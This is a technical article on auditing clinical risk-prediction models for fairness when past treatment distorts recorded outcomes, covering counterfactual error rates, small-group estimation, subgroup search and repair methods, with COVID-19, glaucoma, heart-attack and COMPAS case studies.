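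Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, criticize the common practice of comparing a single estimate with a threshold, which ignores sampling error and treats small groups the same as large ones. For small combined groups, they propose a Bayesian method that gives a range of plausible values at any sample size. In its simplest form, such a method starts by treating every error rate as equally likely and updates this with the recorded counts. If a model caught three patients in a group and missed one, the 95% range for the false negative rate would run from 5% to 72%, uncertainty that the single estimate of 25% doesn't show. The method works with counts of patients, so an auditor who weights the data to correct for treatment would have to adapt it first.

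### The audit of the COVID-19 model

Wastvedt and colleagues applied their framework to a model that a large health system in the US Midwest used during the pandemic. The model estimated each patient's risk of severe COVID-19, defined as intensive care, mechanical ventilation or death. The health system trained it on 1,469 adults who had tested positive within 14 days of acute care. Clinicians used the scores to help decide whether to transfer patients to the system's dedicated COVID-19 hospitals.

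The developers of what appears to be the same model had already evaluated its fairness in *A 12-hospital prospective evaluation of a clinical decision support prognostic algorithm* (Lupei, Li and colleagues, 2022). The paper describes a model from the same state, with the same number of training patients and the same definition of severe disease. The developers calculated its c-index by race and sex for patients in emergency departments and concluded that it performed equitably because every p-value was above 0.05.

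The u-value is designed to prevent this mistaken inference. The p-values are also hard to reconcile with the published intervals. The c-index was 0.82 for white patients (95% interval 0.78 to 0.86), 0.94 for Asian patients (0.90 to 0.99) and 0.96 for Hispanic patients (0.91 to 1.0). Neither of the last two intervals overlaps the one for white patients, which normally means a p-value below 0.05. If severe disease was equally common in every group, only about 10 of the 84 Hispanic patients had it, so these intervals may be too narrow.

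The corrected audit covered 3,519 adults who tested positive between October 2020 and December 2021. Wastvedt and colleagues defined treatment as transfer to a COVID-19 hospital, so a patient with D = 0 could still receive ordinary hospital care. They flagged patients who scored above 0.15, about the 80th percentile. They formed six groups by combining two age bands (54 and under, and 55 and over) with three race categories (79% of patients were white, 14% Black and 7% other). The propensity model used each patient's other illnesses, home medications, earlier emergency visits, laboratory results and vital signs. The rescaled bootstrap used samples of about 1,030 patients.

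With a tolerance of 0.1, the average and maximum summaries had large u-values, which the researchers took as a sign of unfairness. But a large u-value means only that the test could not rule out unfairness above the tolerance. A value near 1 would also be evidence of such unfairness. Most of the unfairness came from differences between older and younger patients, but error rates also differed by race within each age band.

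The researchers interpreted the variance's low u-value as a lack of unfairness on that measure. This result means little, because 0.1 is a very lenient tolerance for a variance. By the paper's definition, the variance for six groups can exceed 0.1 only if two of the groups have error rates more than 60 percentage points apart. An auditor should set a separate tolerance for each summary.

The results for the smaller groups were imprecise. The "other" category had only about 120 younger patients, assuming it was split evenly by age, and the confidence intervals for that group were wide. The researchers could not calculate a confidence interval for the cFNR among younger Black patients because the data contained too few relevant patients for the estimate to vary between samples.

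### What the COVID-19 audit can support

The age gap could arise even if the model predicted every patient's risk correctly. In Lupei and colleagues' equation, each additional year of age raises the predicted odds of severe disease by 3%, so a patient who is 30 years older than an otherwise identical patient has about 2.4 times the predicted odds. Older patients are therefore more likely to score above the cutoff, which tends to raise the cFPR and lower the cFNR for their group, as in the statin example.

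The audit also used readmission to the hospital or death within 30 days as its outcome, whereas the model predicts severe COVID-19. A patient who survived two weeks on a ventilator and then stayed home had severe COVID-19, but the audit counts that patient as not having the outcome. A patient who recovered quickly from a mild infection and returned with a broken hip counts as a missed case. If older patients return to the hospital more often for unrelated reasons, this choice of outcome alone could create a difference by age. The audit can show how well the score identified patients who would return or die, but not how well it predicted severe COVID-19.

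The adjustment for treatment could also bias the corrected rates. It used laboratory results and vital signs from the first 48 hours after a patient arrived in the emergency department. If staff transferred some patients during that time, care at the new hospital could have changed these measurements.

The evidence does not show that the COVID-19 model passed an ordinary audit but failed a corrected one. Wastvedt and colleagues define an observational version of their metric but do not report its value for this model. The developers' evaluation cannot replace that value, because it differs from the corrected audit in almost every respect.

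| | Lupei and colleagues | Wastvedt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,174 with suspected or confirmed COVID-19 | 3,519 with confirmed COVID-19 |
| Outcome | Intensive care, ventilation or death | Readmission or death within 30 days |
| Measure | c-index, recorded outcomes | Error rates without transfer |
| Groups | Race and sex, separately | Age and race, combined |
| Conclusion | Equitable | Unfair on two of three summaries |

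The developers did not compare age groups, where the corrected audit found most of the unfairness. They also did not report error rates by group at any cutoff. At a cutoff of 0.15, the model missed 84 of the 250 patients with severe disease, but the evaluation does not show how many of them were in each group. The COVID-19 case is therefore not an example of a false pass, but it does show that an auditor can carry out a corrected audit with real hospital data.

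### Borrowing information for small groups

The "other" category in the audit combined Asian, American Indian and other patients, whose experiences of health care may be very different. Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, returned to the COVID-19 model with a method that can estimate error rates for such groups separately. It rewrites the cFNR of a group a as the overall cFNR multiplied by a ratio:

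cFNR(a) = cFNR × P(A = a | Y0 = 1, S = 0) / P(A = a | Y0 = 1)

The ratio divides the group's share of the patients in need whom the model missed by its share of all patients in need. Suppose the model misses 25% of patients in need overall. If a group makes up 4% of patients in need but 6% of those missed, the ratio is 1.5 and the group's cFNR is 25% × 1.5, or 37.5%. cFPR has a matching formula.

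This only rearranges the definition, so it adds no information by itself. To estimate the ratio, the researchers fit one model to untreated patients from all groups and use it to predict every patient's untreated risk. This helps because a group's estimate can then draw on all of its members, including treated ones, and on the outcomes of similar patients in other groups.

To justify this, the method assumes that group membership provides no further information about untreated risk once the recorded characteristics are known:

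Y0 ⊥ A | X

This is a strong assumption for a fairness audit, because it rules out one of the main ways a model can fail a group. Suppose a small group has 20 flagged and 80 unflagged patients. In other groups, patients with the same records have an untreated risk of 40% if flagged and 10% if not. The method estimates that the model caught 8 patients in need and missed 8, for a cFNR of 50%. But if doctors often overlook chronic illness in the small group, its unflagged patients may be sicker than their records suggest. If their true untreated risk is 20%, the model missed 16 patients and the true cFNR is 67%.

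Wastvedt and colleagues report that their estimates were robust in simulations that violated this assumption. This is reassuring for moderate violations, but simulations cannot show how large the violation is in a particular hospital. The method is least trustworthy for groups that doctors underdiagnose, even though auditors often need it most for those groups.

The method also needs the probability that a patient belongs to each group, given the patient's recorded characteristics. Calculating this requires neither a risk score nor an outcome, so the researchers can borrow data from patients whom the model never scored. They call this *data borrowing*. They fit one model of group membership to the audit data and another to the outside data, then combine the two predictions:

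h = α × h(outside) + (1 − α) × h(audit)

The weight α is chosen so that h predicts group membership in the audit data as accurately as possible. If the outside patients differ too much from the audited ones, α falls toward zero. In simulations with 100 to 2,000 patients, the new method produced an estimate for every group at every sample size, while the older weighting method often could not. Borrowing from outside patients itself added little unless group membership was hard to predict, for example because the data included many irrelevant characteristics.

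### Five groups instead of three

The second COVID-19 audit included 3,649 patients and used the same outcome, treatment and cutoff as the first. It divided patients by race and ethnicity but not by age. The researchers excluded patients who chose several races or "other", and put 14 Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients in the Asian group because there were too few to analyze separately. The table compares the cFNR estimates in each group, with patient numbers calculated from the published percentages.

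| Group | Patients | Older weighting method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,704 (74.1%) | Usable interval | Slightly more precise |
| Black or African American | 507 (13.9%) | Very wide interval | Much more precise |
| Hispanic or Latino | 230 (6.3%) | Unstable, with fewer than 10 missed patients | Substantially different estimate |
| Asian | 153 (4.2%) | Unstable, with fewer than 10 missed patients | Substantially different estimate |
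| American Indian or Alaska Native | 55 (1.5%) | Estimate of 100%, no interval | Interval from 0% to 100% |

The method helped most for Black patients, even though the model had only 11 recorded false negatives in this group. The two methods disagreed for Hispanic and Asian patients. The researchers suggest that the older method's intervals may have been too narrow, which is plausible with so few missed patients. But the estimates could also differ because the new assumption is violated, and the audit data are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

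For American Indian and Alaska Native patients, the new method replaced an implausible estimate of 100% with a more reasonable one, but the interval ran from 0% to 100%, so the model may have identified anywhere from none to all of the patients in need in this group. An auditor should present this as a lack of evidence, since readers could easily mistake the estimate alone for a finding.

Data borrowing contributed almost nothing to these results. The outside data came from 8,449 patients in the same health system, but the best value of α was 0.004, so their predictions received a weight of only 0.4%. These patients were probably too different from the audited ones to help much. For example, 11.2% of them were Asian, compared with 4.2% in the audit, and their records lacked some of the characteristics. The gain in precision therefore came from pooling information across groups under the extra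 assumption. A hospital that wants useful results for its smallest groups will usually need more patients from those groups, which it could get by combining several years of records or working with other hospitals.

### Does FairLogue measure the same thing?

FairLogue makes this kind of audit easier by providing the calculations in Python. The first of its three components computes ordinary fairness metrics for combined groups, such as the 33-point gap in the glaucoma model. The second corrects for treatment, and Souligne and Subbian call it a "faithful translation" of the framework by Wastvedt and colleagues. The third is for models without a treatment variable and treats group membership as the variable to change.

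Yet Souligne and Subbian describe the second component as reassigning patients to other groups, while the original framework changes only the treatment.

The confusion may come from the u-value, which uses random group labels. Shuffling the labels shows how large a gap chance could produce. It changes only the group in which the auditor counts each patient, not the patient's score or outcome, so it does not estimate what would happen to a patient if they were of another race.

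The FairLogue paper's formula for estimating the cFPR also leaves out the weights:

cFPR = E[S × (1 − Y) × (1 − D)] / E[(1 − Y) × (1 − D)]

This is the ordinary false positive rate among untreated patients. In the two-group example, it gives 17% for Group 1 instead of the correct 40%. The software may still apply the weights that the printed formula omits. An auditor can check by running the software on an example with a known answer before using it on patients.

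In the glaucoma audit, Souligne and Subbian used only the first and third components, so the audit does not test the treatment component. The third component gave u-values near zero at a tolerance of 0.1, and they concluded that the gaps were "statistically indistinguishable" from chance. But a u-value near zero means that the measured gap rarely exceeded the shuffled gaps by more than 10 points. A real gap of 9 points could produce the same result, so their conclusion does not follow.

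Souligne and Subbian also warn that their u-values tend toward zero when group membership is only weakly related to the outcome, whether or not the model is fair. They advise auditors to read the u-values alongside the ordinary metrics. Here, the ordinary metrics are more informative, and the 33-point difference in sensitivity between white women and white men deserves an explanation.

The outcome may be part of that explanation. The model is meant to predict who needs glaucoma surgery, but the data show only who had it. A patient who needed surgery but could not get it counts as not having the outcome. If access to surgery differs between groups, the recorded error rates can mislead in the same way as the spending data that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. Changing the fairness metric or u-value does not correct for this.

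### Searching for groups nobody listed

All of these methods require the auditor to name the groups in advance. Neher and Wolfson instead search the data for groups in which a model performs differently, using what they call an *unfairness tree*. The tree divides the patients in two, then divides each part again, and stops when it finds no further significant difference.

To choose a split, the method starts with doubly robust estimates of each patient's untreated outcome. Suppose patients under 60 account for 40% of the estimated untreated deaths but 30% of the total predicted risk. The discrepancy at age 60 is then 10 percentage points. The method finds the largest discrepancy over all ages and compares it with the results of 500 random shuffles to get a p-value. It does the same for every other characteristic and selects the one with the smallest p-value, if that is below 0.05 after a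 correction for the number of characteristics tested. It then splits the patients at the value where that characteristic's discrepancy is largest.

The method compares shares, so it does not detect an error that changes everyone's predicted risk by the same proportion. If a model predicts half the true risk for every patient, patients under 60 still have the correct share of the total predicted risk, and the tree does not split. The method is therefore suited to finding differences between groups, but an auditor has to check overall calibration separately.

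In simulations with 1,000 patients and a model that was equally accurate for everyone, the tree made a false split 4.8% of the time, close to the intended 5%. It detected large differences in calibration 94% of the time. It identified the characteristics responsible for large differences in 92% of simulations, but for small differences in only 6%. Differences that depended on a combination of characteristics were harder to find. In a small audit, a tree without splits is therefore weak evidence of fairness, as is a nonsignificant test.

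Neher and Wolfson then used data from GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks that enrolled 41,021 patients in 15 countries between 1990 and 1993. They studied 30,510 patients who received either streptokinase or a newer drug, tPA. Streptokinase was the baseline, so the untreated outcome, Y0, was death within 30 days under streptokinase. The trial assigned the drugs at random, so hidden confounding is not a concern. But because every patient received an active drug, the trial is an easy test of the correction for treatment.

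They fitted six models that predict death within 30 days, with similar c-indexes (about 0.78 to 0.82) and generally good overall calibration. The trees still repeatedly split patients by age, sex, blood pressure and Killip class (a measure of heart failure after a heart attack) into groups in which the models performed differently. Trees based on the true positive rate mainly used these four characteristics, while trees based on calibration often split patients by whether they had enrolled in the United States.

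One of the more detailed models underestimated risk in a group of 5,013 patients outside the United States who had no previous cardiovascular disease and a long time to relief. It overestimated risk in a group of 5,993 US patients defined by heart attack location and the absence of severe heart failure. An auditor who compared only men with women or older with younger patients would have missed both groups.

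The estimates for such groups tend to be exaggerated, because the tree chooses splits where the discrepancy looks largest. Neher and Wolfson call them exploratory and checked them in the fifth of patients they had kept out of the search. The pattern of discrepancies was similar in those patients, and excluding groups with fewer than 50 patients made it more stable. They do not yet have a method for confidence intervals that account for the search. A hospital that finds a poorly served group should measure the gap again in new patients before it changes the model.

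## Repairing a model that fails the corrected test

If a gap holds up in new patients, developers can choose from many published methods for making the model fairer. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 clinical studies of such methods, published up to November 2022. In 30 of the studies, the researchers judged their own method effective, but they had no common standard for what counts as a meaningful reduction in bias. A method that successfully equalizes error rates on recorded outcomes can also make the model less fair.

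### Repairs that backfire

Coston and colleagues showed this by applying two common repairs in their simulation, where both groups had the same untreated risk but one got more treatment.

One repair reweights the training data so that recorded outcomes are equally common in both groups. Suppose each group has 1,000 patients, of whom 400 would return to the hospital without nursing visits. The visits always prevent a return, and they reach a random half of Group 1 and a random quarter of Group 2. The recorded returns are then 200 in Group 1 and 300 in Group 2. To bring both totals to 250, the developer counts each recorded return as 1.25 patients in Group 1 and 0.83 in Group 2. Each patient who did not return counts as 0.94 in Group 1 and 1.07 in Group 2, which keeps each group at 1,000, but some of these patients stayed out of the hospital only because of the visits. After reweighting, patients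 who would return without visits make up 44% of Group 1 and 36% of Group 2, although the true share is 40% in both.

Coston and colleagues also found that reweighting equalized the recorded event rates but made the untreated event rates unequal. They reported only event rates for this repair, and the harm to patients depends on how developers use the weights. In the example, a model trained on recorded outcomes would predict an average risk of 25% in both groups, which is too low but equal. A model trained on untreated patients with the same weights would predict 47% in Group 1 and 34% in Group 2.

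The other repair is *post-processing*, which changes a finished model's output. Coston and colleagues started with scores that were equally accurate for both groups and adjusted them until the groups' *generalized* error rates, computed from recorded outcomes, matched. These rates, introduced earlier, use no cutoff. A case with the outcome and a score of 0.7 counts as 0.3 of a miss, and the generalized false positive rate is the average score among cases without the outcome.

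| Generalized rate, before and after | More-treated group | Less-treated group |
|---|---|---|
| False negative, recorded outcome | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.56 → 0.63 |
| False positive, recorded outcome | 0.39 → 0.35 | 0.39 → 0.35 |
| False negative, untreated outcome | 0.50 → 0.58 | 0.50 → 0.64 |
| False positive, untreated outcome | 0.33 → 0.30 | 0.33 → 0.34 |

The adjusted scores met their target, but the 2-point gap they removed was only a side effect of treatment. Among cases that would have had the bad outcome without treatment, the average score fell from 0.50 in both groups to 0.42 in the more-treated group and 0.36 in the less-treated group. The group that had received less help in the past would therefore appear to need less help. This result is to be expected from the theorems on the balance condition.

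The size of the new disparity varied. It was 3 points in one of three other simulated settings and 1 point in the other two. Sensitivity fell more consistently. In all three settings, the false negative rate on untreated outcomes rose from about 0.50 to between 0.61 and 0.65 in both groups.

Recalibration can also backfire, this time by disadvantaging the more-treated group. Roy and colleagues list group-wise recalibration among the standard repairs, but Neher and Wolfson warn that effective treatment makes a sound model seem to overestimate risk. In the reweighting example, a correct model gives both groups an average risk of 40%. Recalibrating it to the recorded outcomes would lower the average to 20% in Group 1, which is treated more, and 30% in Group 2. If every patient had their group's average risk, a cutoff of 25% would then flag everyone in Group 2 and no one in Group 1.

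### Retraining on untreated patients

Developers can avoid this problem by training the model to predict the untreated outcome. Under the assumptions behind the corrected audit, the model can learn this from untreated patients alone. Dropping treated patients distorts an audit because it changes the mix of patients, but it does not change the risk the model has to learn for each kind of patient.

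Weighting the untreated patients by 1 / (1 − π) helps if the model is too simple to fit every kind of patient well. Without weights, it would fit best for the kinds of patients who usually go untreated. Weights are essential if the bedside model leaves out something that influenced treatment. In the earlier frailty example, an unweighted model that omits frailty would predict a 28% risk for flagged patients in Group 1, when their true risk is 40%. The developer still needs frailty in the training data to calculate the weights.

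Coston and colleagues tried weighting in the child-welfare data and saw no improvement, probably because they had plenty of data and a flexible model. Training on untreated outcomes did help. They tested whether each model could predict which investigated cases would end with a child placed outside the home, although they had trained neither model to do this. The model of untreated risk had a c-index of 0.62, and the model of recorded outcomes had a c-index of 0.48, slightly worse than chance.

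A correct model of untreated risk can still have unequal error rates. In the two-group example from the section on weighting, a perfectly retrained model with a 30% cutoff would flag the same patients as before, because those patients have a 40% risk and the others have a 10% or 20% risk. It would still miss 20% of patients in need in Group 1 and 33% in Group 2.

*FADE* (Mishler and Kennedy, 2021) simulated two groups in which 50% and 76% of people would have the outcome without treatment. Even the best possible predictor had gaps between the groups of 7 points in the generalized false positive rate and 5 points in the false negative rate. A standard machine-learning model, trained on the untreated people in a sample of 1,000, had gaps of 22 and 10 points despite a c-index of 0.96. In another simulation, which Mishler and colleagues had adjusted to produce large gaps, the best predictor had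 gaps of 23 and 40 points. Gaps that large are therefore possible but not necessarily typical.

### Flipping some of the flags

Mishler and colleagues offer a repair for a model that a hospital can't retrain, such as a vendor's product. It changes some flags at random, with probabilities that depend only on the patient's group and original flag. Write S* for the new flag and θ(a, s) for the chance that a patient in group a with original flag s gets a new flag. The new error rates are

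- cFPR*(a) = θ(a, 1) × cFPR(a) + θ(a, 0) × (1 − cFPR(a))
- cFNR*(a) = (1 − θ(a, 1)) × (1 − cFNR(a)) + (1 − θ(a, 0)) × cFNR(a)

With two groups there are four probabilities to choose. The analyst picks the ones that minimize

w⁺ × P(Y0 = 0, S* = 1) + w⁻ × P(Y0 = 1, S* = 0)

while keeping the gap in cFPR within a tolerance ε⁺ and the gap in cFNR within ε⁻. The weights w⁺ and w⁻ state how bad a false positive and a false negative are. Every expression is linear in the four probabilities, so this is a *linear program*, which standard software solves quickly.

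Choosing the probabilities takes the same data as a corrected audit. After that, the hospital needs only each patient's group and original flag.

The next table applies the program to the two-group example, counting a missed patient as three times as bad as an unnecessary flag.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, missed | 50 of 250 (20%) | 100 of 300 (33%) |
| Original model, flagged without need | 300 of 750 (40%) | 300 of 700 (43%) |
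| Both rates equal, missed | 83 of 250 (33%) | 100 of 300 (33%) |
| Both rates equal, flagged without need | 321 of 750 (43%) | 300 of 700 (43%) |
| Only cFNR equal, missed | 50 of 250 (20%) | 60 of 300 (20%) |
| Only cFNR equal, flagged without need | 300 of 750 (40%) | 460 of 700 (66%) |

If both rates must match exactly, the best solution removes 21% of the flags in Group 1 and flags 19% of that group's unflagged patients. The model then passes the corrected audit, but it misses 33 more patients in Group 1 and finds no more in Group 2. If only the false negative rates must match, the best solution flags 40% of the unflagged patients in Group 2. This finds 40 more patients in need but adds 160 unnecessary flags. The gap in false negative rates is zero in both cases, so a hospital should also check each group's rates before and after the repair.

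In the simulation with gaps of 23 and 40 points, enforcing exact equality raised the share of wrong flags from 24% to 34%. Mishler and colleagues do not consider this increase substantial, but most clinics would find ten more errors per 100 patients hard to accept.

They also applied the method to COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending, with data on 5,278 defendants in Florida. They counted more than three days in jail as treatment. With a tolerance of 5 points, the method changed 9% of the flags and raised the share of wrong flags from 36% to 39%.

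| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| cFPR, before and after | 43% → 39% | 24% → 42% |
| cFNR, before and after | 30% → 36% | 53% → 41% |

Overall error rose only slightly, but among white defendants who would not have reoffended if released, the share labeled high-risk rose from 24% to 42%. The 95% confidence intervals also included remaining gaps of up to 12 points. Mishler and colleagues treat the analysis as an illustration because the data include little of what judges know.

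The method can also produce a useless model. Flagging everyone or no one always gives the groups equal error rates, and when the method can use only a patient's group and the original flag, one of these may have the lowest weighted error. In the child-welfare data, the best solution flagged every call once a miss counted more than twice as much as a false alarm, and almost none once a false alarm counted more than 1.5 times as much as a miss. In the two-group example, weighting both errors equally would lead to flagging nobody, since even flagged patients have only a 40% risk.

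### Building equal error rates into training

Mishler and colleagues therefore recommend building fairness into training when the hospital has no existing model to preserve. FADE does this by combining several predictors, which can include the hospital's current score, into a weighted sum f. It chooses the weights that minimize

E[(f − Y0)²] + λ₁ × (gap in generalized cFPR)² + λ₂ × (gap in generalized cFNR)²

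with doubly robust estimates in place of the unseen Y0. Larger values of λ₁ and λ₂ penalize unfairness more heavily. A simple formula gives the solution, so a developer can compute thousands of versions and compare their fairness and accuracy. The same record always gets the same score, with no random flips. Mishler and Kennedy report that FADE made COMPAS both substantially fairer and more accurate at predicting untreated outcomes.

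The penalty equalizes average scores, but error rates at a cutoff can still differ. Suppose every patient in need in Group 1 has a score of 0.5, while in Group 2 half have 0.1 and half have 0.9. The generalized false negative rate is 0.5 in both groups. With a cutoff of 0.6, the model misses all of these patients in Group 1 and half of them in Group 2. A developer should therefore check the chosen version's error rates at the cutoff the hospital will use.

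Newer methods address parts of the problem. Kim (2025), in *Semiparametric Inference for Counterfactual Regression under Intervention-Driven Shift*, trains models to predict outcomes under a changed treatment policy, subject to constraints such as fairness. The analyst can multiply everyone's odds of treatment by a factor δ instead of removing treatment, which helps when too few patients go untreated to estimate risk without it. With δ = 0.1, a patient's 75% chance of treatment would fall to 23%. But Kim's fairness examples require equal average predicted risk across groups, sometimes only among patients who share a relevant characteristic. Equal averages would be wrong wherever one group has greater need.

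*Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025) penalizes gaps in true positive rates or overall error rates across several groups at once, which suits audits of groups defined by combined characteristics. The penalty equalizes errors on whatever outcome the developer trains on, so training on recorded outcomes could backfire as before. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) uses "counterfactual" in Kusner's sense of switching a person's group. Its adjustment uses no outcome data, so it cannot target error rates on the untreated outcome. Of these methods, only FADE directly targets counterfactual equalized odds.

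### Changing the cutoff, the tests or the care

Sometimes the hospital can change the cutoff and keep the model as it is. In the two-group example, lowering the cutoff from 30% to 15% would flag everyone in Group 2, because even its low-risk patients have a 20% risk. The model would then miss none of the patients in need in Group 2 but still miss 20% of those in Group 1, so the gap would reverse. An auditor should check a range of cutoffs before concluding that the score itself is the problem.

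A hospital can also set a separate cutoff for each group. Lowering a group's cutoff reduces its misses but adds false positives, so separate cutoffs can usually equalize one error rate but not both. With separate cutoffs, the hospital would treat patients with the same risk differently depending on their group, as in the statin example.

If the gap comes from undertesting, changing the testing policy is a better repair than adjusting the flags. Adjusting the flags cannot reveal which untested patients are sick, but testing more of them gives the developer the missing diagnoses and may lead to earlier treatment. If the visits work poorly for patients who do not speak the nurse's language, the hospital needs interpreters rather than a different score.

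### Chance, race and calibration

Random flips are hard to defend in clinical care because two patients with identical records could get different flags, and a clinician who knows this may trust the flags less. One advantage is that, if staff follow the flags, the flips randomize treatment for some patients, which the next audit can use to check for hidden confounding.

Flipping flags and setting separate cutoffs both require the patient's race or sex every time the model runs. Retraining and FADE need group membership during development, but the developer can leave it out of the final model's inputs. In the review by Gadhoumi and colleagues, five studies tried to reduce bias by including protected characteristics in the model, and four by excluding them.

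In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health care by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. A rule that withdraws a flag because of a patient's race treats people with the same score differently, even if its purpose is fairness. Mishler and colleagues cite another legal principle, disparate impact, which prohibits practices with an unjustifiable adverse effect on a protected group, regardless of intent. These principles can conflict here, so a hospital should get legal advice before it puts race or sex into a flagging rule.

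Equalizing error rates can also make a flag mean different things in different groups. In the two-group example, 40% of flagged patients in each group needed help before the repair. After the repair equalizes both error rates, the share is 34% in Group 1 and still 40% in Group 2. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) treats the conflict between equal error rates and equal shares as the one that remains after random post-processing, and proposes to resolve it by changing the stakes of being classified. That approach assumes people will change their behavior in response, which is a poor assumption for patients at risk of readmission.

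### From a fair score to a fair decision

Equal counterfactual error rates do not by themselves give patients with the same need the same chance of treatment. As the first section explained, Mishler and colleagues' guarantee also depends on how staff decide. If U is the information that staff use besides the flag, the guarantee assumes

U ⊥ (S, A) | Y0

U could be the number of nurses on duty, if staffing is unrelated to patients' groups and flags. Among patients in need, the groups are flagged at the same rate and staffing affects everyone alike, so the groups are also treated at the same rate.

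The condition fails if U differs between groups. Suppose the model flags 80% of patients in need in both groups. Nurses visit 90% of those flagged in Group 1 but only 60% in Group 2, because more Group 2 patients live outside the area the nurses cover. Then 72% of patients in need get a visit in Group 1 and 48% in Group 2. Extending the nurses' area would be a good remedy for this gap, but changing the score would not.

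If staff followed the flag for a random 90% of patients and used their own judgment for the rest, the treatment gap between groups among patients in need could not exceed 10 percentage points. But staff may give the score much less weight than that. Mishler and colleagues cite evidence that judges have little faith in predictions of reoffending and that such tools can have little effect on decisions. There is even less evidence from hospitals, because none of the 35 studies that Gadhoumi and colleagues reviewed tested a repaired model in clinical care.

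## What an audit report should state

Before adopting, keeping or repairing a model, a hospital has to decide whether to believe an audit of it. Equal recorded error rates are not enough to decide this, so the table lists what a reader needs to know. The table's miss rates come from the two-group example used to explain weighting.

| Item | What the auditor should state | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
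| Target outcome | The event, the baseline treatment and the period, such as readmission within 30 days without nursing visits | A stand-in, such as spending, that differs between equally ill groups |
| Treatment in use | What counted as treatment, when it had to start, and whether staff saw the score | Recorded outcomes that past decisions, or the model itself, have changed |
| Treatment rates | The share treated in each group at equal untreated risk | Unequal treatment that could cause a false pass or a false alarm |
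| Testing rates | The share tested in each group at equal risk, and the share of tests that were positive | Cases that both the doctors and the model may have missed |
| Counts | Untreated patients with and without the outcome, by group and flag, and the largest weight | An error rate that depends on a handful of patients |
| Both sets of error rates | Recorded miss rates of 44% and 44%, corrected rates of 20% and 33% | How much the verdict depends on the correction |
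| Assumptions | What influenced treatment and testing, what the record omits, and which patients the audit left out, including those with no recorded race | Hidden confounding, or results that do not apply to some patients |
| Bounds | The possible gap under a stated limit on hidden confounding | Whether a plausible unrecorded factor could change the verdict |
| Tolerance | The largest acceptable gap in each error rate, chosen in advance | A threshold chosen to fit the result |

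Treatment rates are easy to misread because patients with the same flag may not be at equal risk. In the two-group example, staff treated 20% of unflagged patients in both groups, even though those patients' untreated risk was twice as high in Group 2 (20%) as in Group 1 (10%). The auditor should therefore compare the groups' treatment rates among patients with the same estimated untreated risk.

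The counts show how small a gap the audit could have found. Roy and colleagues use a formula for the smallest gap in true positive rates that an ordinary audit has an 80% chance of detecting:

smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

Here n is the number of patients with the outcome in the smallest group, and p is the reference rate, set to 0.3. With 30 such patients, the smallest detectable gap is 33 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point gap takes about 1,300 such patients in each group, and a corrected audit needs more.

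The tolerance is easier to judge as a number of patients. If a group has 300 patients in need each year, a miss rate 5 percentage points higher than another group's means 15 more missed patients a year.

### Pass, fail and "cannot tell"

A model passes only if the whole range of plausible gaps, after allowing for chance and hidden confounding, lies within tolerance for both error rates. A low u-value alone does not justify a pass, since a small audit can easily produce one. The model fails only if the whole range for at least one error rate lies outside tolerance. In every other case, the auditor should report "cannot tell". These invented verdicts on a readmission model use a tolerance of 5 points.

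The model passes. Among patients who would return within 30 days without nursing visits, it misses 20% in both groups. Among the other patients, it flags 10% in both groups. The audit covered 10,000 patients in each group, and the 95% intervals for both differences between groups lie within 3 points of zero. The recorded false positive rate is higher in Group 1 (22%) than in Group 2 (13%) because visits prevented more returns in Group 1. The hospital assigned visits by lottery within each district and the audit weighted patients by district, so unrecorded risk factors should not have biased the result.

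The model fails the audit. Among patients who would return if they received no visits, it misses 20% in Group 1 and 33% in Group 2, although the recorded miss rate is 44% in both. The audit covered 10,000 patients in each group, and the 95% interval for the 13-point gap is 10 to 16 points. Chart reviews suggest that staff favored sicker patients for visits to a similar degree in both groups. Even if patients who received visits would have been twice as likely to return without them as similar patients who received none, the gap would be about 14 points.

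An audit may also conclude that it *cannot tell* whether the gap exceeds the tolerance. Suppose the estimates are again 20% and 33%, but the audit covered only 1,000 patients in each group. The 95% interval for the gap is 4 to 23 points, which includes the tolerance. No one has reviewed charts to learn how staff chose patients for visits. If hidden confounding changed treated patients' risk by a factor of 1.5, in opposite directions in the two groups, there might be no gap. Using three years of records instead of one would narrow the interval to about 8 to 19 points, and a chart review could address the doubt about confounding.

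An auditor using only recorded outcomes would have failed the first model for its 9-point gap in false positive rates and passed the second.

### What published studies report

Few published models come with this much information. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Rountree, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 highly cited papers, 23 on cardiovascular disease and 22 on COVID-19. None evaluated a fairness metric, and 21 included no data on race or ethnicity.

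That result depends partly on what counts as a fairness metric. Rountree and colleagues did not count comparisons of a model's performance between groups, such as the c-index for each sex or race, although they found these fairly often. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025) did count them in *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, which collected 62 fairness metrics from 41 studies. Only 18 of the metrics were designed for healthcare, and only one measures clinical utility, by calculating net benefit for each group. None of the 62 corrects for treatment, because the review excluded metrics that require counterfactual predictions, so it cannot show how many of those exist.

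Of the 62 metrics, 47 compare predictions with recorded outcomes. The other 15 do not use outcomes, and Matos and colleagues suggest they may be more suitable when the records reflect unequal access to care. One of them compares the share of patients the model flags in each group. This avoids relying on distorted outcomes, but it penalizes a model for flagging more patients in a group with greater need. Counterfactual error rates avoid both problems if their assumptions hold.

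Matos and colleagues also rate equalized odds as "inadvisable" because a single measure that combines two error rates is hard to interpret. An auditor can address this by reporting both rates for every group. The report should also include confidence intervals for these rates, since the review found that most fairness metrics are reported without them.

A repair to a risk model may be reported as successful without having helped the patients who need treatment. All 35 studies that Gadhoumi and colleagues reviewed were retrospective and used group fairness metrics. Nine resampled or reweighted the training data, and seven recalibrated the scores. Both repairs can backfire when treatment differs between groups. Only three studies changed the outcome that the model predicts.

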